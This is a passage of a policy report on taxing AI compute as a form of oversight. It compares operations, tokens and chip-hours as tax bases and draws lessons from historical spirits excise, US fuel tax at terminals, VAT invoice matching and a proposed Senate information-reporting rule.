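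Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on the developer's own measurements. If the developer in the example reported 30% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 2.6 × 10^26 and the tax on operations would fall by $12 million. The taxes on electricity, chips and chip-hours would not change.

When a developer publishes enough detail, each estimate can be used to check the other. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100-hours for the Llama model, at a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the hardware formula gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 16% more than the design-based figure. The extra hours probably include interruptions and work outside the main run. The two estimates agree well, but Meta had published every input, and most leading developers no longer do.

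The EU accepts errors of this size. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30%. For the example run, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.5 × 10^26 operations, and that whole range is above both the European and the Californian threshold. A rough estimate is enough to apply a threshold unless the run is close to it or the developer has split the run to stay below it. A tax in proportion to operations needs a more precise estimate, because a 30% error in a $48 million tax bill is about $14 million, which is enough to be worth disputing. The tax would therefore push governments to measure operations more precisely than safety rules now require, which is one of the better arguments that it would add to oversight.

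A tax on operations would first require agreement on which operations to count. The count in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes pre-training (the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities about what to count create loopholes. They also want accounting standards that do not discourage developers from reducing risks. A tax on every operation would discourage this, because it would make safety testing and safety training more expensive.

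A counter on the chip could replace the estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already have counters that track operations, memory access and power use. But they were designed for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's low-level software can access them. One proposal would build 10,000 small security blocks into each chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors, to deduct each authorised calculation from an allowance. Another would put the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Neither had a working prototype when the paper appeared in April 2026. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. Even if chipmakers started now, a tax could not rely on these counters before about 2032.

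Operations are therefore the best of the five units for describing the size of a training run, but also the hardest to verify independently. A count of operations doesn't show who did the computing or where, so that information would have to come from the name and address on the tax return.

### Tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list by finding the sequences of characters that occur most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages break into several.

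The number of tokens in a message can vary widely with the language and the tokenizer. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it showed how many tokens its old and new tokenizers needed for the same short greeting. The count fell from 27 to 24 in English and from 145 to 33 in Gujarati. A fixed tax per token would have cost a Gujarati speaker more than five times as much as an English speaker with the old tokenizer, and about 1.4 times as much with the new one. The new tokenizer would have cut the government's revenue from the Gujarati greeting by about three quarters.

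Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, raised a broader objection. He told Bloomberg Government that digital things can be divided and rearranged endlessly, so it is hard to say what one token is, and that a tax whose base nobody can identify is "in trouble". This objection is strong against a flat charge per token, like the one Tom Steyer proposed, but weaker against Irwin and colleagues' tax, which is a percentage of the bill. If a company switches to a tokenizer that produces half as many tokens and doubles the price of each, the tax stays the same. Irwin and colleagues still suggest separate rates for different model families, to allow for differences between tokenizers and languages.

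A percentage tax solves the problem for the tax collector, but a safety body would still receive token counts that it cannot compare between companies. Customers and auditors often cannot see the reasoning tokens a model generates before it answers, so they would find it hard to detect a false count. A safety body could use token counts to learn who sells AI services and roughly how much customers use them, but not where the chips are.

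Irwin and colleagues discuss a tax on operations as one of the most serious alternatives to their own token tax, and they concede that it may be easier to audit. Their main objection is that the same operations can serve many purposes, whereas a token record can show which model produced the text and whether that model was fine-tuned. The government could then charge different rates for different models. They also rate the risk to innovation as high for a tax on operations and low for a tax on tokens. The token tax would apply only to final consumption, so it would exempt AI development and even a chatbot that one business sells to another.

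Those exemptions make sense for a tax on consumption, but they exclude much of what a safety body would want to see. Operations are the better tax base for oversight because they include training and internal use. Chip-hours also cover both and are easier to check.

Irwin and colleagues would welcome a combination of the two taxes, which might be more informative than either alone. Suppose a company reports 240 million chip-hours and 100 trillion tokens sold, from a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so serving customers took about 4 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, that would account for 12% of the chip-hours, and an official could ask what the company did with the other 88%. But chips often run less efficiently when serving customers, and at 10% utilisation the sales would account for 46% of the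 chip-hours. An official could use this estimate to question a large amount of unexplained computing, but it is too rough to prove that a secret training run took place.

### Why the amount of compute is a weakening guide to danger

Even a perfect count of operations would be useful only if more operations meant a more capable model. That was a reasonable assumption when developers used similar methods and most of the work went into pre-training. It has become less reliable because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

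*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured some of this improvement directly. Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined factor might be about 44. If so, a model that took 10^25 operations to train with the methods and data of 2019 would take about 2 × 10^23 with those of 2025, far below the EU's threshold.

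The experiment cannot establish that figure for large models. Its biggest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the threshold, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. They also argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a comparison of small runs would miss.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, not counting staff or experiments, and noted that compute gets cheaper over time. As it does, more companies will cross any fixed threshold, and crossing it will be weaker evidence that a company is near the frontier.

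Evidence about the largest models comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, and perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Lower is better on both. Pachocki wants developers to use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of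 capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The same thing has happened among open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability among reasoning models with equally good pretraining still rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to closed models.

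Meters are still useful despite these results, because reinforcement learning also runs on chips. A tax on chip-hours would include it, as would the EU's definition of training compute. But an official who estimates a model's compute from its pre-training text alone would miss a stage that now accounts for much of the model's ability.

Pre-training itself then began to improve much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last, so steady growth in compute would have produced a slowdown. OpenAI either put far more compute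 into pre-training, learned to use compute much better, or did both. The loss figures alone are not enough to tell which, but a record of the chip-hours in each run would help.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing capacity at once. If so, a yearly total of the company's compute would have given little warning of the jump, because OpenAI had the capacity before it had the better models. The jump might also be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz reports a concern from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and notes that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer.

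Loss would not easily replace compute as a measure of danger either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Loss also could not be read from an electricity meter or a cloud bill, because it measures the quality of a model's predictions.

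Models can also become more capable after training if developers let them reason for longer, or have them try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* gives an illustration in which this extra computing lets a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers expanded reasoning, inference compute and reinforcement learning. These three changes came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

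Meters that cover all computing would count this extra inference, which training thresholds exclude, but would not show how a company used it. The same number of chip-hours could answer millions of routine questions or keep thousands of copies of a model working on a single cyberattack.

The hardest case for any meter is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger one's ability without repeating its training. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere further trained an existing open-weight model on 1,000 problems with reasoning generated by one of Google's models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. With some extra reasoning time, the resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. At $2 per chip-hour, a 10% tax on that training would have been about $1.40.

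Training the two models that s1 was built on still took a great deal of compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that new abilities, and their risks, will appear first in models that need large amounts of compute. If that remains true, counting chip-hours can help a government identify which companies might reach a dangerous ability first, but it will be much less useful for finding companies that copy the ability afterwards.

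## Spirits and fuel duty: control at the point of production

Long before companies rented out chips, governments were measuring goods whose makers wanted to underreport them. An excise, a tax on a particular good, is easiest to collect where the good is made or where it leaves bulk storage. In the nineteenth century, British and American excise officers controlled distilleries so closely that they knew most of what went on inside. The modern American fuel tax requires far less intrusion because nearly all fuel passes through a small number of depots.

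### Inside a licensed distillery

Spirits are valuable, easy to carry and easy to make in secret. High duties pushed much of the trade in Scotland and Ireland underground between 1770 and 1820, according to The Courier, a Scottish newspaper. One annual report from Inverness listed more than £75,000 in fines, of which officials collected barely £3,000. The Scotch Whisky Association's *The 1823 Excise Act* recounts that Parliament responded with a law that set a £10 fee for licensing a still. Duty also fell, and stills had to be above a minimum size and fixed in place so that nobody could remove them when an officer came to inspect.

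Later laws were much more detailed. Two of the fullest are Britain's *Spirits Act 1880* and the *Act imposing Taxes on distilled Spirits and Tobacco* that the US Congress passed in 1868. The American law required anyone with a still set up to register its location, type, capacity, owner and purpose. Before a new still left the workshop, its maker had to tell the tax assessor who would use it, where, and how much it could hold. An assessor could then look for stills that a maker had reported but no owner had registered. Britain also licensed people who kept stills for purposes other than making spirits, and the *Revenue (No. 2) Act, 1861* let officers enter their premises too.

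The United States and Britain both made distilleries easy to inspect. An American distillery had to give officers keys to its gates and doors, and could not block access with a fence higher than five feet. A British distillery had to be within a quarter of a mile of a market town or provide lodgings for its officers at a rent of no more than £15 a year. British officers could enter at any hour and dig up the ground to look for hidden pipes.

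A distiller heats a fermented liquid, called wash, and condenses the vapour. The first pass often gives a weak spirit called low wines. Distilling that again gives the finished spirit, along with impure portions called feints that go back into the still. The British law allowed each vessel to serve only one of these purposes and required the distiller to give the excise a drawing of every fixed pipe. Both countries required the same pipe colours: red for the fermenting liquid, blue for low wines, black for spirits and white for water.

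The most tempting place to steal untaxed spirit was where it left the still. In Britain it ran into a spirit safe, a padlocked box with glass sides. The distiller could watch the liquid, test it with instruments inside the box and direct the flow with handles outside, but could not take any out. The Whiskey Wash's *What Is A Spirit Safe?* traces the device to 1823 and the Port Ellen distillery, and notes that until recently only the tax officer could open it. Closed pipes then carried the spirit to a locked receiver, where an officer measured it. American distilleries had locked cisterns instead, and the government could order them to install meters at their own expense.

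Someone could still defeat a lock, so the British law measured each batch at three stages and charged duty on whichever measurement gave the most. The earliest measurement relied on chemistry. As sugar turns into alcohol the wash becomes less dense, and the fall in density shows roughly how much alcohol it contains. For every 100 gallons of wash, the law assumed one gallon of proof spirit (spirit of a standard strength) for each five degrees of fall, where a degree is a thousandth of the density of water. If the density of 10,000 gallons fell by 50 degrees, the distiller owed duty on:

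(10,000 ÷ 100) × (50 ÷ 5) = 1,000 gallons of proof spirit

If only 900 gallons reached the receiver because someone had drawn off the rest, the distiller still owed duty on 1,000. Representative Casar's token tax likewise takes the larger of two measures. The American law based the tax on capacity as well as materials. Officials surveyed how much each distillery could produce, and the owner owed tax on at least 80% of that amount. A distiller who wanted to pause work had to let an official lock the furnace doors.

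Whisky can spend years in a cask before anyone buys it, and few distillers could afford to pay the duty as soon as they made it. Both countries therefore let them store spirits in bond, which means in a warehouse under official control, and pay when the spirits left. The government kept hold of the spirits until the duty was paid, and in Britain it was an offence to open a bonded warehouse unless an officer was present.

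### What the officers learned

The American officer posted to a distillery, called a storekeeper, kept a daily log. It recorded all the grain and other materials that arrived and who sold them, the fuel used, every repair and who made it, and the name and address of every worker. The distiller kept books on the same subjects and also had to list customers. The sworn returns, due three times a month, covered only materials and output. An official who read the logs could also learn who supplied the distillery, how fast it was growing and how much spare capacity it had.

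The equivalent records for AI would cover purchases of chips and power, new equipment and perhaps staff movements. A safety body would find these records more useful than the total on a tax return. But a compute tax would produce them only if the law required companies to keep them and let inspectors read them.

Even resident officers could know little about what happened in front of them if it did not affect the duty. In 1883 a member of Parliament asked about the whisky that distillers gave their workers, who drank it in a spirit store that was locked unless an officer was present. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the Treasury minister Leonard Courtney replied that the excise did not know how much the workers drank, because the duty rules already included an allowance for waste. An inspector sent to a data centre to count chip-hours might likewise pay little attention to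 what the models there could do.

Distillers could also bribe officers. In 1875 the US Treasury broke up the Whiskey Ring, a group of distillers in St Louis and other cities who paid revenue officials to overlook untaxed whiskey. Investigators could not trust the officers' logs, so they compared shipping records with the taxes paid. Prosecutors won more than 100 convictions. Both countries withdrew their resident officers in the 1980s and came to rely on the distillers' own records, backed by audits.

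### Fuel tax at the terminal

American refineries send most of their fuel by pipeline, ship or barge to terminals, the tank depots where trucks load fuel for retailers. The country has about 1,300 terminals and roughly 150,000 filling stations, so a tax authority has far fewer sites to monitor if it watches the terminals instead of the stations.

Between 1980 and 1994, according to the National Academies, the US federal fuel tax rose from 4 to 18.4 cents a gallon and the average state tax from 9.8 to 20.8 cents. By the mid-1980s organised criminals were running large evasion schemes known as daisy chains. A string of companies sold the same fuel to one another on paper until one of them, usually a shell with no assets, issued an invoice falsely showing the tax as paid. By the time an auditor traced the paperwork to that company, it had disappeared.

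Wholesalers were responsible for paying the federal diesel tax until 1993, when Congress moved the collection point up to the terminal. *Diesel Fuel Excise Tax Change* (1996), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, examines the change. The position holder, the company that has contracted to store the fuel at the terminal, now owes the tax when the fuel leaves. The tax is therefore already due before distributors further down the supply chain trade the fuel.

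The IRS can check the quantity a position holder reports against reports from other companies. Each month the terminal operator, often a different company from the position holder, reports how much fuel came in, how much went out and whose it was. Pipeline, ship and barge operators file monthly reports of what they delivered to each terminal and collected from it. Suppose a terminal starts the month with 2 million gallons of diesel, a pipeline operator reports delivering 10 million, and the tanks hold 1 million at the end. Then 11 million gallons must have left, and the position holders have to account for all of them. To hide a million gallons, they would need both the terminal operator and the pipeline operator to file false reports. A terminal operator that stores fuel for an unregistered company can also become liable for the tax, so it has good reason to check that its customers are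 registered.

These reports show how much diesel left a terminal, but the tax also depends on how the fuel is used. Diesel for highway trucks is taxable, while much the same fuel is exempt when it runs an excavator or heats a home. Since 1993, untaxed diesel has had to be dyed. An inspector who finds dyed fuel in a highway truck's tank can prove misuse without examining accounts, and the penalty is $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever is greater. The rules at first required blue dye in some fuel and red in the rest. GAO reports that the government settled on red because aviation officials feared someone might put blue diesel in an aircraft by mistake.

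### What happened to evasion

Dyeing gave economists a good way to measure evasion, because honest customers had little reason to change what they bought. Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, compared fuel sales before and after dyeing began in October 1993. Diesel sales rose by 26%, while sales of heating oil, an untaxed product that works just as well in a truck, fell by a similar amount. Both changes were larger in states with higher taxes and in states where audits were probably more costly. Before the dye, heating oil sales had also responded less to cold weather, which makes sense if trucks were burning much of it. Growth in road haulage would not easily explain these patterns.

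Marion and Muehlegger also estimated that before dyeing, a 10% increase in the tax rate raised revenue by about 6%, but would have raised it by about 8.5% without evasion.

Tax receipts suggest an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. GAO found that federal diesel tax collections rose by $1.2 billion, or 22.5%, in 1994, excluding the effect of a rate increase, while highway use grew by only about 2.2%. After allowing for economic growth and higher refunds, the Treasury attributed $600 million to $700 million of the increase, about 12% of the previous year's collections, to better compliance. That estimate does not separate the effects of the dye, the move to the terminal and tougher enforcement on the roads.

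Evaders adapted quickly. Marion and Muehlegger found in an earlier working paper that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, neither of which had to be dyed, rose after dyeing began. GAO describes one method, in which a retailer mixes a gallon of untaxed kerosene into two gallons of taxed diesel and sells all three at the full price. In 1997 Congress extended the dye rules to kerosene, effective July 1998.

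Research on state taxes gives better evidence about the effect of the collection point. States tax diesel as well, some collecting from retailers and others from firms further up the supply chain, and several have changed their system. In *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016) used these differences to test a standard economic prediction that prices don't depend on which firm hands over the tax. They found instead that when states moved collection up from retailers, drivers paid substantially more of the tax in the pump price, and revenue rose.

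This is probably because retailers had more chances to cheat. Suppose the tax is 20 cents a gallon but filling stations on average pay only 10 cents of it. Competition will tend to hold the pump price about 10 cents above what it would be without the tax. If a wholesaler pays in full before the fuel reaches any station, every station's costs rise by 20 cents and pump prices rise by about the same amount. A state that moved its collection point may have tightened enforcement at the same time, which would exaggerate the measured effect of the move, but the result fits what happened to the federal tax.

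### From stills to chips

Most of these controls have a rough equivalent in AI.

| Excise control | AI equivalent | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery | Chip maker | Who buys chips, and how many | The buyer may rent or sell them to others |
| Licensed distillery | Data centre | Where computing happens, and who rents it | One site may serve many customers |
| Register of stills | Chip register | Who holds which chips | Idle and busy chips look the same |
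| Spirit safe or sealed meter | Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of its own state | How much work a chip did | No proven version that resists tampering |
| Bonded warehouse | Deferring the tax on training until the model goes on sale | Which unreleased models exist | The government cannot lock up a file |
| Dye | Technical limits on chips sold for exempt uses | Whether someone is misusing an exempt chip | Software may remove the limit |

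The refinery is the least convincing match for a chip factory. A truck burns a gallon of diesel once, usually soon after the fuel leaves the terminal, so the amount leaving the terminal is close to the amount used. A chip works for years, and a tax paid when it left the factory would be the same whether its owner used it to train models or to serve customers. A chip maker is more like the workshop that made the stills, and the notice that American law required from still makers would suit chip makers well.

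British excise law forbade distillers to use a vessel for anything but its registered purpose, with a £500 fine for breaking the rule. A similar rule for AI chips would be very wasteful, because the same chips can run a model for customers by day and train a new one at night. A chip register could record each chip's purpose, as the register of stills did, but the entry might be out of date within hours.

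An operation also leaves no physical residue. An officer who missed a day at the distillery could still measure the casks, and the British rules allowed a shortage of up to 3% in the spirit store before a distiller faced a fine. A finished training run leaves an electricity reading, some logs and perhaps a model, and the developer controls most of these. The chemistry linking wash to spirit also stayed the same every year, whereas the number of operations a chip gets from a kilowatt-hour changes with each generation. A 3% gap between two estimates, which was grounds for suspicion at a distillery, would therefore not be suspicious for a training run.

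A sealed meter on the chip would help with this, if engineers can build one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such devices don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find. Excise seals worked much the same way, but a distillery had only a few pipes and spouts to seal, whereas a large AI cluster has tens of thousands of chips.

Fuel dye is harder still to copy, because there is no way to attach a mark to a computing operation. The nearest attempt put a limit on the chips themselves. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards designed to run slowly when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would buy other products. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by the following year miners had found ways round it on most of the others. Customers would have much more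 money at stake in getting round a limit on AI training.

A litre of diesel is also much like any other litre. Spirits vary in strength, so excise officials converted their volumes to proof gallons. Officials could similarly convert different chips to H100 equivalents, but there is no common unit for the danger posed by AI systems.

Storage in bond may be the control most worth copying. A tax on training could fall due only when the developer starts selling access to the model, provided the developer reported the run when it began. If the tax were $48 million, as in the previous section's example, a year's delay would be worth about $2.4 million at 5% interest, which is ample incentive to report. The government would then learn about the model before its release. But a developer could use a model internally for years without selling access, so the law would need to set a date by which the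 tax fell due regardless of sales.

### Choosing the collection point

The fuel studies favour collecting tax from a few large firms high in the supply chain. For AI, those firms would be the chip makers, since Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips. Collecting the tax there would cost the least. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chip manufacturing may not stay as concentrated as it is now.

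The chip maker is the wrong place to collect a tax meant for oversight, because it does not know what happens to its chips after the sale. The IRS can tax fuel at the terminal because, apart from exempt uses, it does not need to know who burns the diesel, whereas a safety body mainly needs to know who uses the chips. Compute providers are a better collection point because they already know which customer used how many chips and for how long, and they are also few and large.

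The roles at a fuel terminal would carry over fairly well to a compute tax. The AI developer would be the position holder and owe the tax on its chip-hours. The compute provider would report those chip-hours every month, as a terminal operator does, and would owe the tax itself if it rented chips to an unregistered customer. If a developer rented from several providers, the tax authority could add up the chip-hours they reported under its taxpayer number.

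The arrangement works less well for a developer that owns its data centres, because then the same company would file both reports. The authority would need figures from elsewhere, such as chip makers' notices of sale and the utility's meter readings. (VAT does something similar when it matches a buyer's invoices with a seller's.)

Refunds could reveal some of what compute is used for. When someone buys taxed diesel and uses it for heating, the buyer or seller can claim the tax back but has to state the use. If a compute tax exempted weather forecasting or university research, those users would pay the tax first and then have a reason to explain how they used the compute. Some of these explanations would be false. According to GAO, the IRS had detected several fraudulent refund schemes in the fuel tax and did not know how common they were. GAO also warned that refunds on kerosene might bring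 claims from thousands of retailers, all of whom the IRS would have to monitor.

The firm at the collection point should also own assets the government can seize. The American whiskey tax was a first claim on the distillery, its equipment and the land under it, whereas a daisy chain depended on a company with nothing to seize. A data centre that cost billions of dollars is excellent security for a tax, and its owner cannot hide it or move it quickly. But the owner can build the next one abroad. Fuel refined abroad has to enter through a port or a pipeline, where the government can tax it, while a model trained abroad can be sent as a file or used over the internet. Domestic developers would therefore have to report the chips they rent abroad, and the tax authority would have no equivalent of a terminal operator's report to check their figures against.

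## VAT and information reports: making trading partners report on each other

The terminal operator's report on fuel is useful because it comes from a second company that has no reason to hide the sale. Value added tax (VAT) extends this idea to most of what businesses sell. A business charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it paid on its purchases, so it wants an invoice for everything it buys. The number of countries with a VAT grew from 47 in 1990 to over 140 (Pomeranz, *No Taxation without Information*, 2015). The United States has no VAT but requires many information reports, in which one party tells the tax authority about its dealings with another.

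### How a buyer's credit exposes a seller's missing sale

Suppose a country charges VAT at 10%. A chip seller sells $100 million of chips to a compute provider. The provider sells $160 million of chip time to an AI developer, which sells $250 million of subscriptions to consumers. These prices exclude tax, and the firms buy nothing else.

| Firm | Sales | VAT charged on sales | Credit for VAT on purchases | Payment to the government |
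|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | $100 million | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| Compute provider | $160 million | $16 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| AI developer | $250 million | $25 million | $16 million | $9 million |

The government collects $25 million in total, as it would from a 10% sales tax on the subscriptions alone.

Suppose the provider reports only $100 million of its sales. It would seem to owe nothing, because its $10 million credit would cancel the $10 million of VAT it reports charging. But the developer has invoices showing $16 million of VAT and claims a credit for all of it. An auditor who compares the two firms' records will find a $6 million gap, which corresponds to $60 million of unreported sales.

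The provider could ask the developer to leave the same $60 million off its own books. The developer would then lose $6 million in credit, which is what the provider would save, so together the two firms would gain nothing. They would gain only if the developer also hid some of its sales to consumers, who cannot claim a credit and have little reason to ask for an invoice. Evasion can therefore begin with consumer sales and spread back up the chain.

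This weakness matters more to a tax authority than to a safety body, because a few million dollars of unreported chatbot subscriptions would not conceal a large training run. A safety body most wants to see the compute provider's sale to the developer, and the developer has a strong reason to keep that invoice.

VAT could be especially revealing about a developer that has nothing to sell yet. The training run in the earlier example used $480 million of chip time. If the developer rented the chips, it would pay $48 million of VAT and have no sales to set it against. It would have to report its purchases whether it claimed a refund or carried the credit forward. In Chile, a refund claim triggers an automatic audit, and officials are suspicious of firms whose purchases exceed their sales month after month.

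How much a government learns without an audit depends on what firms have to submit. When Pomeranz did the research, most Chilean firms kept handwritten books, which officials saw only if they audited the firm. Ecuador requires firms that want to deduct their purchases to submit a monthly list of suppliers, with each supplier's tax number and the amount bought. A similar list would show which developers buy from which compute providers, but not how many chips they rented or what they used them for.

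### Evidence from Chile, São Paulo and Ecuador

Pomeranz tested whether invoices deter evasion in an experiment with the Chilean tax authority. Starting in December 2008, the authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen small and medium-sized firms, warning that irregularities could lead to an audit. About 307,000 similar firms received no letter. If invoices already deterred firms from misreporting sales to other firms, the warning should have affected reports of those sales less than reports of sales to consumers.

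The warning raised the median firm's declared VAT by 7.6% over the next four months, while a letter about the tax authority's website had no clear effect. Among firms that sold to both businesses and consumers, the warning made a firm 1.33 percentage points more likely to report higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. The effect on sales to other firms was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The same pattern could appear if firms thought the warning was about consumer sales in particular, but Pomeranz saw no sign of this when testing the wording in interviews.

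A second experiment covered 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that the authority suspected of evasion. The authority notified half of them of a coming audit. Because of delays and a large earthquake, officials audited only about 27% of the firms, but those audits identified 2,829 suppliers and customers. The notices made the firms' suppliers 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, and had no measurable effect on the firms' customers. This fits the credit mechanism, because a firm that expects an audit wants invoices for its purchases, and its suppliers then have to declare the sales.

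Before the notices, the paper trail had done little to stop evasion among these firms. Pomeranz therefore says it is misleading to call VAT "self-enforcing", as is common, because invoices deter evasion only when someone might check them. If the result carried over to AI, auditing a few developers would also improve reporting by their compute providers. But evidence from the suppliers of small Chilean farms is a poor guide to how Microsoft or CoreWeave would behave.

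A VoxDev review of tax research also describes the argument that a firm finds it harder to under-report when more employees and trading partners know the truth. Few companies trade large amounts of compute, and some own stakes in their customers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. A secret agreement to under-report would therefore involve few companies, although many employees at each might notice it.

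The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to fix VAT reporting on sales to consumers. From October 2007, shoppers who gave their taxpayer number at the till received a share of the VAT the shop paid, worth about 1% of the purchase on average. They could also enter a monthly lottery, check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, Naritomi used the tax returns of 605,994 firms to compare retailers with wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms.

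The programme raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years. Retailers also claimed more expenses, but tax revenue still rose by 9.3% after the cost of the rewards. The effect was larger in sectors with many customers and small purchases, where a shop would have to strike many secret deals to keep cheating. After a first complaint, a firm issued 7% more receipts and reported 3% more revenue. The state did not choose retailers at random, so some of the difference could have another cause, but retailers' revenue and the comparison group's had moved closely together before the programme began.

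A scheme like this is probably unnecessary for AI developers, because most consumers pay for subscriptions by card or through an app store, and the payment company has its own record. Rewarding developers' employees for reporting could be more useful, because they might know about a cluster that the company left off its tax return.

Evidence from Ecuador is less encouraging. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority compared companies' income tax returns with their customers' purchase lists and with card, customs and bank records. It then sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that seemed to have understated their revenue. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10% to 20% of the companies filed a corrected return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most companies simply did not comply, and legal obstacles made them hard to prosecute.

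The companies that filed a correction also raised their claimed costs, by an average of 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The authority's sample notice shows a company that declared $190,500 of revenue when other records indicated $255,300. If that company corrected the whole $64,800 and raised its costs at the average rate, its taxable profit would rise by only about $2,600. Companies most often added the costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which officials could not easily check.

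A developer could respond to a compute tax in much the same way. If its providers' reports established how many chip-hours it used, it could claim that more of them qualified for an exemption, such as one for academic research. Naritomi suggests that false costs are harder to claim under a VAT than under an income tax, because the credit one firm claims must match the tax another firm owes. But a developer's claim about what it used chips for involves no second party who could confirm it.

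Many of the corrections in Ecuador only repeated what officials already knew, which limits their value even to a safety body that might accept the lost revenue in exchange for accurate sales figures. When a notice gave the authority's own figure for revenue, 36% of the companies that filed a correction copied it exactly. Those that adjusted their revenue closed, on average, 93% of the gap between what they had first reported and the authority's figure. When the notice left the figure out, they closed only 36% of the gap. An official who has a provider's record of a developer's chip-hours should therefore ask for the developer's own count before disclosing the provider's.

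### What section 6050BB would reveal

Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, which would create a tax that AI companies pay in shares, would also add a new information report under Section 6050BB. Any business that spends more than a set amount in a year on AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics would have to file it. The business would have to give the IRS each supplier's name, address and the amount of the purchases, and send each supplier a statement of the total reported.

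The bill takes the amount from section 448(c)(1) of the tax code, part of a rule that lets smaller businesses use simpler accounting. The IRS adjusts the amount for inflation every year. *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) sets it at $32 million for tax years beginning in 2026.

The reports would produce a partial map of the AI industry's customers:

| Transaction | Would the buyer report it? | What the government would still not know |
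|---|---|---|
| A cloud company buys $5 billion of AI servers | Yes | The number, type and location of the chips |
| A developer rents $480 million of chip time | Unclear | Whether it trained a model or served customers |
| A bank buys $40 million of access to a very large model | Probably | What the bank does with the model |
| A start-up buys $10 million of chips | No | That the purchase took place |
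| A consumer buys a chatbot subscription | No | That the purchase took place |

The most serious problem is that the bill may not cover rented chip time. It defines an AI data centre as buildings and equipment, AI computing infrastructure as chips and products that contain them, and AI services as developing, distributing or selling a large model. A company that rents chips by the hour has not clearly bought any of these. The Treasury might be able to include rentals through regulations, but it would be safer for Congress to name them in the statute, because several leading developers rent most of their compute.

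Even with rentals included, some large training runs would fall below the reporting threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $32 million buys 16 million chip-hours. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, that is enough for about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, so the developer would have to report it unless the developer spread the spending over several years or companies.

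A buyer might easily avoid filing by spreading its purchases over several companies. The bill counts related companies together when it tests whether an AI company has more than $200 million of receipts, but section 6050BB has no similar rule for buyers. Twenty subsidiaries that each bought $30 million of chips could together spend $600 million without filing, unless the Treasury's regulations prevented it.

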